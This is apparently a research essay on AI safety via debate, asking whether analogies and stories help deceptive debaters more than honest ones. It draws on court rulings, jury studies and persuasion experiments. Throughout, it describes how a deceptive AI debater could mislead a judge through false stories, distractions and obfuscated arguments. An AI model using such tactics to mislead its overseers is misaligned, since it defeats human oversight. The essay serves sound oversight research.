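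The appeal court's main objection was that the puzzle encouraged jurors to guess, since some of them might recognise the statue from the first or second piece. It also objected to the arithmetic, because six pieces out of eight suggests that being 75% sure is enough. A higher figure would not have solved this problem. In a federal case cited by Cantil-Sakauye, the prosecutor described a 500-piece puzzle with eight pieces missing, which is 98.4% complete, and the appeal court still disapproved of putting a number on reasonable doubt.

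The court ruled that the prosecutor had committed misconduct but let the conviction stand. The defence lawyer had attacked the comparison in his closing speech, and the trial judge had then reread the correct definition of reasonable doubt to the jurors. The evidence was also strong. The victim said that the defendant had punched her in the ribs, an X-ray showed that two were broken, and the only defence witness admitted that she had not watched the whole argument.

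### The outline of California

Prosecutors kept using similar pictures. In *People v. Otero* (2012), one showed jurors a map of California with San Diego in the north and argued that they could identify the state despite the mistake. The California Court of Appeal again found misconduct and again upheld the conviction, partly because the trial judge had told the jurors to disregard the map.

In *People v. Centeno* (2014), the Supreme Court of California overturned a conviction from a trial in which the prosecutor had shown jurors an outline of California and described an imaginary trial about which state it was. Some of the imaginary witnesses left things out or got them wrong, but she said that nobody could reasonably doubt the answer. The real case depended almost entirely on the word of a child who had first denied that the defendant touched her improperly and then, after a series of leading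 questions, said that he did.

The court pointed out that the outline revealed the answer before any of the imaginary witnesses had spoken. The prosecutor had also suggested that the jurors could convict if her account of the evidence was reasonable. This lowers the standard of proof, because a juror may think it reasonable to believe that a defendant is guilty and still have a reasonable doubt.

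The comparison was no worse than those in the earlier cases, but this time nobody had answered it. The defence lawyer didn't object, so the trial judge didn't correct it, and the prosecutor had saved it for her final speech, when the defence could no longer reply. A defendant whose lawyer fails to object normally can't challenge the argument on appeal. The court considered the challenge anyway because it decided that the lawyer's failure to object had deprived the defendant of effective legal help. The case was close, and the court thought it reasonably probable that the prosecutor's argument had affected the verdict.

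Even so, the court declined to ban analogies and diagrams about reasonable doubt, and said it would continue to judge them case by case. It expressly approved of charts and comparisons based on the evidence.

### Do such comparisons change verdicts?

The California judges relied on their own sense of how jurors would react. Researchers do not seem to have run an experiment on the puzzle comparison, but they have tested other ways of explaining reasonable doubt, including an analogy that trial judges themselves use.

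Pennsylvania's standard instruction describes a reasonable doubt as one that would make a sensible person hesitate before acting on an important matter in their own life. The defence lawyer Michael Cicchini, in *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt*, argues that the comparison is poor because people choose jobs, homes and spouses despite serious doubts. He quotes research finding that the "hesitate" wording considerably lowered the standard of proof people applied. California courts have similarly objected when prosecutors compare a guilty verdict to the decision to marry, noting that between 33% and 60% of marriages end in divorce.

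Some trial judges define reasonable doubt correctly and then tell jurors to search for the truth. Cicchini and Lawrence White (2016) tested this extra instruction on 300 mock jurors, and those who received it convicted significantly more often than those who received only the definition. They found the difference again in a follow-up, *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*, in which jurors told to search for the truth were also nearly twice as likely to believe that they could convict despite a reasonable doubt.

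The experiments tested the phrase "search for the truth," which is not an analogy, and jurors probably pay more attention to a phrase from a trial judge than to a prosecutor's puzzle. Cicchini was also campaigning to have the phrase removed from Wisconsin's instructions. But the experiments cast some doubt on the assumption in *Katzenberger* that jurors who hear the correct definition will follow it, since the mock jurors heard it too.

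### Weighing proof against prejudice

American federal courts have a general test for evidence, as opposed to lawyers' arguments, in Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A trial judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value, which is how much it legitimately helps to prove something. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it is likely to lead jurors to decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one. The rule also covers other dangers, such as confusing the issues or misleading the jury. Because the danger has to *substantially* outweigh the value, the judge can't exclude evidence under this rule when the two are about equal.

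In *Old Chief v. United States*, Justice Souter (1997) explained how to apply the test. Johnny Lynn Old Chief was arrested after a fight involving at least one gunshot. The charges included assault and possessing a gun despite an earlier conviction for a serious crime. That earlier crime was also an assault, and Old Chief feared that jurors who knew this would assume he had done the same thing again. He offered to admit that he had a qualifying conviction if the prosecution would not name the crime. The prosecutor refused, and the jury heard about the earlier assault and convicted him on every charge.

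The US Supreme Court ruled for Old Chief by five votes to four. Souter reasoned that a trial judge should compare the disputed evidence with whatever else could prove the same point, and discount its value if an alternative proves the point equally well with less risk of prejudice. Otherwise a lawyer could always try the most inflammatory version first and, at worst, have to use the milder one. Old Chief's admission proved everything the law required about his past, so naming the assault added only the risk of prejudice.

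By the same reasoning, a debater could replace the story of Rosa and the milk with one sentence saying that a boy drank milk left out overnight and did not get ill. The sentence proves as much as the story without making the judge want things to turn out well for Rosa.

### Souter's defence of stories

Souter was careful not to let defendants use such admissions to take a prosecutor's story apart. In general, he wrote, the prosecution may prove its case with evidence of its own choosing, because "a syllogism is not a story". He gave several reasons:

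- One piece of evidence can prove several things at once. An account of a shooting may show who fired, why, and what they intended.
- Jurors expect certain kinds of proof. If the charge involves a gun and the prosecutor doesn't produce one, they may hold its absence against the prosecution.
- Jurors who hear a story with a gap in it may wonder what somebody is hiding from them.
- It is hard to send a person to prison, and a concrete account of what the defendant did can help jurors to accept that responsibility.

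The earlier conviction was an exception because it established Old Chief's legal status and was not part of the story. The jury could follow the events of the fight without knowing what he had done years before. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, one of four dissenters, argued that an unnamed crime would puzzle jurors as much as any other gap in the story, and that evidence that directly proves part of the offence can't be *unfairly* prejudicial.

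The first three of Souter's reasons could apply to an honest debater, whose case may also be easier to follow as a connected account. The fourth, which concerns moral courage, has little to do with finding the truth and doesn't apply to a question such as whether milk is safe. Souter was also thinking of a story that helps jurors reach an honest verdict. Pennington and Hastie's experiments on the order of evidence support his view that stories are powerful, but in those experiments whichever side had its evidence in story order gained the advantage.

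### Asking jurors to put themselves in a party's place

American courts generally forbid "golden rule" arguments, in which a lawyer asks jurors to imagine themselves as one of the parties. A lawyer for an injured pedestrian may describe the accident and the months in hospital, but may not ask the jurors how much money they would want if it had happened to them. Courts reason that jurors who picture themselves as the victim stop being neutral and decide from sympathy or self-interest. Some federal courts apply the ban only to arguments about how much money to award, while others also apply it to arguments about who was at fault.

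The rule may have less effect than it seems to. When Green and Brock told readers to imagine being the older sister in the story of the murdered child, the instruction didn't reliably make them more absorbed than other readers. Those readers were not deciding on compensation, so such an instruction might matter more in a courtroom. But if a story can absorb people without one, a lawyer can obey the rule and still have much of the same influence.

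### Leaving it to the opponent to object

Each of these rules forbids only a particular use of a device. A prosecutor may still use diagrams, tell the story of the crime and describe the victim's suffering. This protects honest advocates, but someone has to recognise each misleading use when it occurs, and courts mostly leave that to the opposing lawyer. Centeno's lawyer missed a comparison that an appeal court had already condemned. When Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts in their debates, they found that honest debaters had also missed things.

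Objecting can also be risky. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that when a lawyer challenged evidence and the judge allowed it anyway, the dispute made the evidence more influential.

The California cases also gave prosecutors little reason to stop. Courts upheld the convictions in two of the three cases despite the misconduct, and the prosecutor in *Centeno* used her outline of California after the warning in *Katzenberger*. A lawyer who expects a rebuke at worst may decide that a persuasive comparison is worth the risk. An AI debater trained only on verdicts might use one too.

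### Can jurors disregard what they have heard?

If an objection succeeds, the trial judge usually tells the jurors to disregard what they heard. Appeal courts presume that jurors obey, although many lawyers and judges doubt it. In 1949 the Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson called that presumption "unmitigated fiction". Another court compared the instruction to telling jurors not to smell a skunk that has been thrown into the jury box.

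Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, thinks this pessimism is exaggerated. He argues, in effect, that the skunk is a false analogy. Jurors can't choose not to smell a skunk or forget a fact on demand, but judges only ask them not to rely on the fact. Some scholars think even this is impossible once jurors have built the fact into a story. Sklansky answers that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence comes in, so they may be able to remove a fact as well as add one.

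Experiments have not settled whether telling jurors to ignore evidence works. Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence influenced verdicts and that telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the influence. Sklansky reviewed 33 studies and found that the instruction sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. In a study from the 1950s, jurors who were told to ignore a driver's insurance awarded more money than they otherwise would have.

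Sklansky also criticises the design of many of the studies. Some researchers compared jurors who received the instruction with jurors who had never heard the evidence, which he likens to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with healthy people. This comparison can show whether an instruction works perfectly, but not whether it helps. Others found no statistically significant effect and concluded that there was none.

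In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) asked 624 people to judge a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. Some learned that he had an old conviction, and some of those were told to disregard it. Neither the conviction nor the instruction made a significant difference to the verdicts, so the instruction had little to undo. Adding four measures to the instruction, such as having jurors promise in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, reduced convictions compared with the instruction alone, but the difference was only just significant on a test that looked for a change in one direction.

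Jurors may be more willing to disregard evidence if they know what is wrong with it. In a 1997 study that Sklansky lists, they ignored a secretly recorded conversation when the trial judge said it was unreliable, but did so less consistently when the judge said the recording was illegal. In another study, though, jurors disregarded an earlier conviction only when nobody gave them a legal explanation. An opponent who shows why an analogy fails is giving jurors a reason to consider it unreliable, as the judge did with the recording in the first study.

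Most of this research is about facts, such as a conviction or a confession, and an analogy may be easier to correct. When the trial judge in *Katzenberger* reread the definition to the jurors, they had a proper standard to use in place of the puzzle, and they didn't have to ignore anything they had learned about the punch. However, Blanchette and Dunbar's readers often remembered what an analogy implied as something they had read, and an instruction to ignore the analogy might not correct those false memories.

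Sklansky also reports that instructions tend to work better when jurors deliberate, perhaps because they remind one another what to disregard. In one study, the instruction appeared to work completely for jurors who deliberated and only partly for those who decided alone, as the judge in an AI debate usually does. But it changed the deliberating jurors' verdicts without changing what they believed. A juror who still suspects that the defendant is guilty can vote to acquit because the prosecution hasn't proved it, whereas the judge of a debate has to choose one of the two answers.

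## Why a deceptive debater might gain more

The case for banning analogies and stories from AI debates has four premises:

1. Judges draw more from analogies and stories than the evidence supports.
2. An opponent cannot cheaply undo this.
3. The deceptive debater gains more from it than the honest debater.
4. A ban costs less than it saves.

Someone could accept the first two claims and still reject a ban, because analogies and stories might help honest and deceptive debaters equally. Even if deceptive debaters do gain more, the ban's supporters have to show that losing some honest explanations does less harm than the deception the ban would prevent.

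### Whether judges draw too much

Judges seem to overrate analogies and stories, but the size of the effect varies widely between experiments. In Pennington and Hastie's experiment, putting one side's evidence in story order changed conviction rates by 15 to 32 points. Metaphors for crime changed opinions by only a few points, and Bohan and Keane's participants found analogies less convincing than plain facts.

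*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) explains how a sensible person could come to prefer a false story. It assumes that people choose whichever account makes the known facts most likely. Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, and an investor has to estimate the chance that a sixth will succeed. If the chance has in fact been the same every time, and the investor began with no idea what it was, the correct estimate is 57%. But a persuader who wants the investor's money says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the three successes count. This story makes the entrepreneur's record more likely than the true one does, so the investor accepts it and raises the estimate to 80%.

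The false account also fits the record better. If the chance of success never changed, the probability of two failures followed by three successes was 1 in 60. If it changed after the second company, the probability was 1 in 12. An investor who compares these figures will choose the false account, but its advantage is inflated because the persuader picked the turning point after seeing the results. A change could have come after any of the first four companies, and the average probability over those four possibilities is about 1 in 26. Using that average reduces the false account's advantage from a factor of five to a little over two. The investor should also ask how often entrepreneurs change at all.

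Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people make neither correction, can't think up stories of their own, and don't distrust a persuader with something to gain. Jurors build their own stories, and a debate judge knows that both sides want to win, so the theory probably exaggerates the danger. But in *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) found that when people chose between an advisor's story about a company's results and the true process behind them, they picked the advisor's story 49% of the time.

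### What a reply costs

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), he had just watched Silvio Berlusconi argue with a journalist on television. Nobody derived the factor of ten from measurements, and some bad analogies, such as the comparison of milk with an unlocked car, take one short sentence to answer.

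The household budget analogy is harder to rebut. "A government must live within its means, as a household must" is only 11 words long, but the opponent has to explain how a government's finances differ from a household's, and the judge may want evidence for each difference. How much work a reply takes depends largely on how much the judge already knows about the analogy's target, and few people understand government borrowing as well as they understand how milk spoils.

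A deceptive debater's advantage also depends on who has the burden of proof. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) notes that the effort needed to refute a weak claim protects it, because the person making the claim can act as though they have done their part and leave others to disprove it. A judge can shift some of that work back by asking the debater who drew the comparison to defend it.

Irving and colleagues proposed a rule that would make replying much easier. In their holiday example, if one debater proposes Alaska, the other counters with Bali, and the first then switches to Hawaii, the judge should award the debate to Bali, because abandoning an argument counts as admitting defeat. A deceptive debater could not then offer five analogies and hope that one survives, because the opponent would have to refute only one. However, it is difficult to get judges to follow the rule when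 they still find the other four convincing.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a problem that arose when people debated physics questions under more structured rules. Some dishonest debaters made only true claims that together implied something false. The rules required the honest debater to choose one claim to dispute, but none was false. The researchers' solution was to let debaters also argue about which answer was better given everything both sides had claimed. An opponent of the household comparison could then agree that households and governments both borrow and pay interest, and dispute only the conclusion drawn from this. The researchers also let debaters cross-examine a saved copy of their opponent, so that nobody could make an ambiguous statement early on and decide later what it had meant. This would be useful against analogies, which often don't make clear what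 corresponds to what.

Barnes and Christiano found no solution to what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument out of many plausible steps, at least one of them false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater can say only that some step is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the opponent as reduced to random guessing. If one step in thirty is false, checking a step at random finds the mistake one time in thirty. Sound arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest debater can make the same vague complaint about them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a newer protocol meant to reduce the problem without relying on the opponent to solve every step.

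Most analogies are too short to hide a flaw this way, and the opponent knows to check the connection between the two things being compared. A long story is more like an obfuscated argument, especially when the honest debater knows the ending is wrong but not which event the storyteller misrepresented.

In their debate experiment, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. No debater could point out the new jargon or the new fallacy, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a reply works. Only 30% of judges correctly identified the rewritten side, and those judges chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Pointing out the trick might therefore help. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and judges who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

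### A judge with limited patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out mathematically when the honest side should win. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of facts, and two debaters who know them all take turns revealing one each. The debaters never lie, because the judge could check and punish a lie. The judge draws the right conclusion from each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to show, and stops listening after a fixed number of turns.

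An honest debater who has time to reveal every fact the answer depends on can ensure that the judge reaches the right answer, whatever the opponent does. But if the answer depends on even one more fact than the debater has time to reveal, the judge can be as wrong as possible even when both debaters make only true statements.

Kovařík and Carey describe several ways this can happen. One is that the true answer may need more proof than the false one. Suppose a carton of milk is safe only if the dairy was clean, the lorry was cold, the refrigerator worked and nobody left the carton out. If the milk is safe, the honest debater has to establish all four conditions, while the deceptive debater only has to avoid mentioning them. But if somebody did leave the carton out, the honest debater can win with that one fact. Whoever defends the claim with more conditions is at a disadvantage, and a detailed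 false story has many conditions.

A deceptive debater might also use a distraction, such as truthfully revealing that the refrigerator lost power during the night. The honest debater then has to show that the power soon came back and that the door stayed shut while it was off. If each side has five turns and the honest debater needs four for the main case, the one turn left is not enough to do this. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater can force an opponent to spend any number of turns on one distraction if the question is complicated enough.

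A debate can also remain undecided until the last fact comes out. For example, the answer might depend on whether an odd or even number of switches are on. However many switches the debaters reveal, the judge still gives each answer a 50% chance if one switch is hidden. If the judge instead expects most switches to be off, each switch revealed to be on reverses the judge's confident opinion.

Misleading analogies could waste an honest debater's turns, as the power cut does. The judge in this model forgets about a distraction as soon as somebody explains it, but the people in Musolff and colleagues' experiments were still influenced by a description they knew to be irrelevant. Real judges could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even when the honest debater has time to reveal everything. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges and outright manipulation to later work.

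### What each side has to work with

A deceptive debater can compare milk to a car, a bicycle, a savings account or anything else that makes carelessness look harmless, and the judge never sees the comparisons that support the opposite conclusion. An honest debater has fewer comparisons to choose from, because a sound analogy must rely on a connection that also holds for milk.

An honest debater, meaning one that argues for the true answer, has no scruples about misleading analogies if it is trained only to win. It can use both sound and unsound analogies to support the true answer, while a deceptive debater rarely finds a sound analogy for a false conclusion, so the honest debater has more analogies to choose from. But the deceptive debater needs them more, because it may have little else to offer when its evidence is weak, whereas an honest debater with strong evidence may win without them.

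Stories can also hide gaps in the evidence. If Rosa's son is sick at four o'clock, a deceptive debater can blame the milk and make up each step between the milk on the kitchen counter and the sick boy at the school gate. An honest debater may know that the milk was fine but not why the boy is ill, which leaves their story without a satisfying ending.

On the other hand, the opponent can attack each step the deceptive debater supplies. An analogy also commits the debater to its implications. If milk on the counter is like an unlocked car, then the tenth night should be no more dangerous than the first, and the opponent can ask whether the debater would drink the milk after ten nights. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments should help the honest side, since it is easier to stay consistent when describing what actually happened.

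The honest side should also benefit because a true account fits the evidence better, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example of the entrepreneur shows that this advantage is limited. The true account didn't conflict with any of the evidence, but it attributed the run of successes to luck, while the false account offered an explanation for it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that false stories do best when chance plays a large part in what really happened, as it does in financial markets.

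They also calculated how much it helps the honest side to choose its story freely. Suppose the investor is willing to consider any account of the entrepreneur's record. The persuader can raise the investor's estimate from 57% to 99% against a rival who insists on the true account, but only to 76% against a rival who wants the investor to believe the correct figure and will use any story that leads there. That rival's best story fits the record 29 times better than the true account does, but it is false, so the investor gets closer to the correct figure by believing something untrue. A rule that held only honest debaters to accurate stories would make them much weaker, while a rule against all stories would restrain the persuader as well.

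These arguments don't establish which side gains more in general. The deceptive debater's advantage should be largest when the truth involves luck or unknown causes and the judge can't check the target, and smallest when there is plenty of evidence and one clear mechanism explains it.

### The log-odds test

The comparison between the two sides is easier to make with numbers. Write the log-odds of a correct verdict as

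m + h − d

where m is the honest debater's margin from plain argument, h is what analogies and stories add for the honest debater, and d is what they add for the deceptive one. The odds of a correct verdict are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. If judges are right 70% of the time without analogies or stories, the odds are 7 to 3 and m is about 0.85.

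| Honest gain (h) | Deceptive gain (d) | Log-odds | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 78% |

A ban sets h and d to zero and returns accuracy to 70%. It therefore raises accuracy only if d − h, the deceiver's net gain by this measure, is positive.

Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. If a fact is twice as likely to turn up when an answer is true as when it is false, learning it doubles the odds and adds 0.69 to the log-odds, whatever the judge believed before. Kovařík and Carey use this to analyse debates in which each argument is a separate reason for or against. Percentages don't add this way, since a judge can easily go up ten points from 50% but can't from 95%.

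The same scale shows what training will reward. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) scores a method of supervision by how much better an AI system does when it argues for the true answer than for the false one. The score is the logarithm of the judge's belief in the system when it argues for the true answer, minus the logarithm when it argues for the false one. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, this equals the log-odds of the true answer. Training rewards honesty as long as the score is above zero. With m at 0.85, the deceiver's net gain would have to exceed 0.85 before training favoured lying. On a closer question, where plain argument gives only 55% correct verdicts, gains of 0.4 for the honest debater and 0.8 for the deceiver would reduce accuracy to 45%, and training would begin to favour the false answer.

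To measure h and d separately, researchers would need to run the same debates under four conditions. With an honest gain of 0.4 and a deceptive gain of 0.8, they should find:

| Who may use analogies and stories | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | 70% |
| Only the honest debater | 78% |
| Only the deceptive debater | 51% |
| Both debaters | 61% |

Liu and colleagues came close to this design, but they fitted one effect for both sides, which assumes that h equals d. If the sides were otherwise evenly matched, their 8.6 points correspond to about 0.35 in log-odds. They have published the participants' responses, so others could estimate the two effects separately, but with only 369 judges the estimates would be rough. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 61% requires about 430 verdicts in each condition, and smaller differences require thousands.

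### What the formula leaves out

The gains will vary between debates, and that alone can make judges less accurate. Suppose judges would be right 70% of the time without analogies and stories, which help the honest debater by a net 1.5 in log-odds in half of all debates and help the deceptive debater by the same amount in the other half. The average net gain is zero, but judges are now right 91% of the time in the first half and 34% in the second, or 63% overall. Banning analogies and stories could therefore help even if neither side gained more on average.

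The formula also leaves out who speaks first. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the order makes no difference when the arguments are independent, but otherwise the second speaker can have an advantage. They suggest swapping the order as a check, because if the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. Judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the researchers kept the same order for every version of a story, and there were only four stories, so the stories themselves may explain some of the difference.

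Adding h and subtracting d assumes that each side's gain is the same whatever the other side does. Pennington and Hastie's experiment allows a rough check because it varied the order of each side's evidence separately. If the two effects had added up in log-odds, 48% of students would have voted "guilty" when both sides had their evidence in story order. The actual figure was 59%, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

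Schwartzstein and Sunderam predict a more damaging interaction between competing stories. When two persuaders want opposite conclusions and the audience will consider any story, each has to make the known facts look unsurprising, or the other will offer a story that explains them better. Once the facts seem unsurprising, they no longer change the audience's beliefs, so the investor returns to the 50% estimate they started with. In a debate, competing stories would then cancel the effect of the evidence as well as each other's effects, and the honest debater's margin m would shrink even if h and d were equal.

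Finally, h and d can change as the debaters improve. Training rewards whatever wins, and a debater with weak facts has more reason to improve its stories. If both gains start at 0.4 and training raises them to 0.6 for the honest debater and 1.2 for the deceptive one, accuracy falls from 70% to 56%, and a test on untrained debaters would not have revealed the problem. Training could also help the honest debater more. In debates about school mathematics, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the truth was larger when the debaters were more persuasive. But they used only 100 questions and one AI judge, and arithmetic gives debaters little opportunity to mislead with stories.

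## Whether stories help weak cases more than strong ones

Few experiments compare how much stories help true answers with how much they help false ones. Several vary the strength of the evidence instead, which is a close substitute because a deceptive debater usually has the weaker evidence. If stories help weak cases more than strong ones, they should usually help the deceptive side more.

### Facts alone and facts inside a story

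In *Strategic Storytelling*, Krause and Rucker (2020) ran three experiments in which people read facts either alone or inside a story. Some people read strong facts and others weak ones. For example, a fictitious mobile phone could survive a fall of 30 feet in the strong version and 3 feet in the weak version. Stories made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less persuasive. In one experiment, the researchers also asked participants for their email addresses, and 34% of those who read strong facts alone agreed, compared with 18% of those who read the same facts in a story.

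Krause and Rucker suggest that stories reduce counterarguing by making people think less about the facts in general. Readers caught up in a story may fail to notice that 3 feet is unimpressive or that 30 feet is impressive.

The drop from 34% to 18% is about 0.85 in log-odds. If verdicts moved that far, an honest debater who won 70% of debates by plain argument would win only half of them after adding a story. This only illustrates the size of the effect, since the percentages measure how many people gave out an email address, not verdicts. An honest debater with strong evidence could avoid the loss by not telling a story. The deceptive debater would still gain from telling one, so a ban on stories would then hurt only the deceptive side.

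### Strong and weak reasons for absorbed readers

Another experiment seems to point the other way. In *Argument Strength and the Persuasiveness of Stories* (2018), Schreiner, Appel and colleagues had 82 German students read four short stories on subjects such as a blind date and a road trip. In each story, a character made a claim that few students strongly believed, such as that smoothies are unhealthy or that tuition fees benefit students, and gave three reasons for it. Other students had already rated how well each reason would convince a friend, and on a seven-point scale the weak reasons averaged 2.2 and the strong ones 5.2. The researchers also scrambled the plots of half the stories, but always left the argument in the fourth of five paragraphs.

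Students' attitudes moved towards the character's claim in every condition, even when the reasons were weak. Strong reasons worked slightly better, with average agreement of 3.74 out of 7 compared with 3.51 for weak ones. The difference was largest among students who had disagreed most with the claim a week earlier.

When the plot was intact, the quality of the reasons mattered most to the most absorbed readers. Students who were more absorbed agreed more with the claim when the reasons were strong, but absorption made no significant difference when the reasons were weak. If absorption stopped people from evaluating arguments, the quality of the reasons should have mattered least to the most absorbed readers.

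This result is fragile. The link between absorption and agreement was significant in only one of the four conditions, with a p-value of 0.04, and it would not be significant after correcting for testing four links. Schreiner and colleagues also had no direct evidence that absorbed readers thought harder about the reasons. They had asked students to list their thoughts and mark passages they doubted, but most students misunderstood the instructions.

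### Can both results be right?

Krause and Rucker's experiment compared facts in a story with facts alone, whereas Schreiner and colleagues' experiment compared strong and weak reasons when both were in stories. Suppose strong facts persuade 60% of readers on their own and 50% in a story, while weak facts persuade 20% on their own and 35% in a story. The story hurts the strong case and helps the weak one, as Krause and Rucker found, but strong facts in a story still persuade more readers than weak facts in a story, as Schreiner and colleagues found.

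The finding about absorbed readers is harder to reconcile with the idea that stories make people think less about facts, but the materials may explain it. Schreiner and colleagues put all three reasons in one paragraph, where a character openly argued for something. *Fact versus Fiction* (Krause-Galoni and Rucker, 2024) reports four main experiments on advertising in which grouping arguments together inside a story made people think about them more without making the story less absorbing. Strong arguments could therefore be more persuasive when grouped. A story may favour weak evidence mainly when the storyteller scatters it through the plot.

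The audiences and measures differed too. People judging an unfamiliar phone rely mostly on the facts they are given, while students already have opinions about tuition fees. Krause and Rucker measured how well a message sold a product, and Schreiner and colleagues measured agreement with a claim. Any of these differences could matter. Testing the grouping explanation would require an experiment that varies both the placement and the strength of the facts and includes a condition with no story.

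### Making a story fit the record

A storyteller can also offer a new explanation of facts that everyone already has. Barron and Fries studied this with a game about financial advice. An advisor and an investor both saw whether a fictitious company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that its chance of success could have changed only then. The advisor sent the investor three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success before it, and the chance after it.

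The investor now had to estimate the chance, and a more accurate estimate made a bonus more likely. A third of the advisors also benefited from a more accurate estimate, a third from a higher one, and a third from a lower one. Investors knew this, but not which kind of advisor they had.

One record in the paper has failures in years 1, 4 and 9 and successes in all the other years. Suppose an advisor who wants a low estimate claims that the company now has a 30% chance of success. The table shows how well three accounts fit this record. Fit is the probability of the record under each account, divided by its probability under the best-fitting account.

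| Account | Change of chief executive | Chance before | Chance now | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting account | After year 4 | 50% | 83% | 1.00 |
| Low claim, same date | After year 4 | 50% | 30% | 0.03 |
| Low claim, later date | After year 8 | 75% | 30% | 0.56 |

The claim is hard to believe with the earlier date, because the new chief executive succeeded in five years out of six. The later date leaves the new chief executive with one failure and one success, and the old one gets the credit for the other good years. Changing the date and the earlier chance of success makes the account fit 22 times better, although the claim about the present is the same.

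Advisors who wanted a high estimate tended to overstate the current chance and understate the earlier one, and those who wanted a low estimate did the reverse. The strategy worked even when investors knew that the advisor had seen only the same ten-year record. Barron and Fries later estimated the effect in this version at 4.8 percentage points.

In another version, advisors knew the true figures. Investors whose advisors had a conflict of interest misjudged the true chance by 15.3 points on average. Their estimates were 9.3 points further off when the advisor lied than when the advisor told the truth, which conflicted advisors did about 30% of the time.

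The advisor's explanation did not cause all of this, since a bare claim can also influence people. To separate the two, Barron and Fries showed some investors all three numbers and others only the claim about the present. On average, adding the explanation made no difference. Compared with a bare claim, the best-fitting explanations brought estimates about 0.8 points closer to what the advisor claimed, while the worst-fitting ones left them about 3.1 points further away. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a bad explanation reduces an advisor's influence more than a good one increases it.

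This result is less favourable to weak cases than Krause and Rucker's. A story about a phone can distract readers from a weak fact, but an explanation of a company's record leads them to check it against that record, so an advisor can exaggerate only so far before it stops fitting.

It is also a very minimal story, consisting of three numbers and a change of chief executive, with no character who wants anything. By the definition used here, it is closer to a causal explanation than to a narrative, so a rule against narratives might not cover it.

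### Three attempts to protect investors

Barron and Fries tried three ways of protecting investors from advisors who knew the true figures:

- They told investors what their advisor stood to gain.
- They asked investors to work out their own account of the record before hearing the advisor's.
- They hid the record from advisors, who then could not tailor an account to it.

None of these brought investors' estimates closer to the truth on average. The second result is discouraging because it suggests that thinking about the question first may not protect a judge. The third is surprising because advisors could no longer choose the date of the change to suit the record.

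Telling investors about the advisor's incentives moved their estimates about 1.6 points closer to the truth when a conflicted advisor lied, but about 2.4 points further away when a conflicted advisor was truthful. The second effect was not statistically significant on its own, though the difference between the two effects was. Investors became more suspicious of conflicted advisors but no better at telling which ones were lying. The judge of a debate is in much the same position, because knowing that both debaters want to win doesn't show which of them is honest.

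Barron and Fries planned a stronger test in *Narrative Persuasion 3* (2025), which adds an explicit warning that advisors with a conflict of interest may bias their messages. They planned to recruit 720 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point reduction in the original 4.8-point effect. The study would probably not detect a reduction of only a quarter.

### Choosing between two accounts

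Investors received two accounts, one from a computer and one from a human advisor, and had to choose the one with the more accurate claim about the present. In the first round, when the computer always gave the true process, investors preferred the advisor's story 49% of the time. A third of the advisors wanted the investor to be accurate, so the 49% does not measure how often deceivers succeeded. The advisors also saw the computer's account before writing their own, so they could respond to it.

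In the next four rounds, the computer always gave a true account of the present, but it sometimes chose the date and the earlier chance to fit the record well and sometimes picked them at random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points more likely to choose the computer's account when these details fitted well. An advocate who is truthful about the present can therefore also gain from a well-fitting story, even if its other details are invented.

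Facing a better-fitting rival account also led the human advisors to send accounts that fitted the record better, and those with a conflict of interest exaggerated a little less. This benefit may not carry over to debates in which researchers assign the answers. An advisor can exaggerate less by claiming 60% instead of 80%, but a debater who has to defend a false answer can only improve the story supporting it.

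Investors did not always choose the account that fitted better. Barron and Fries estimate that investors would choose an account with a fit of 1.0 over one with a fit of 0.5 only about two times in three. This inconsistency limits how much a deceiver gains from a well-fitting story and how much an honest debater gains from having the facts on their side.

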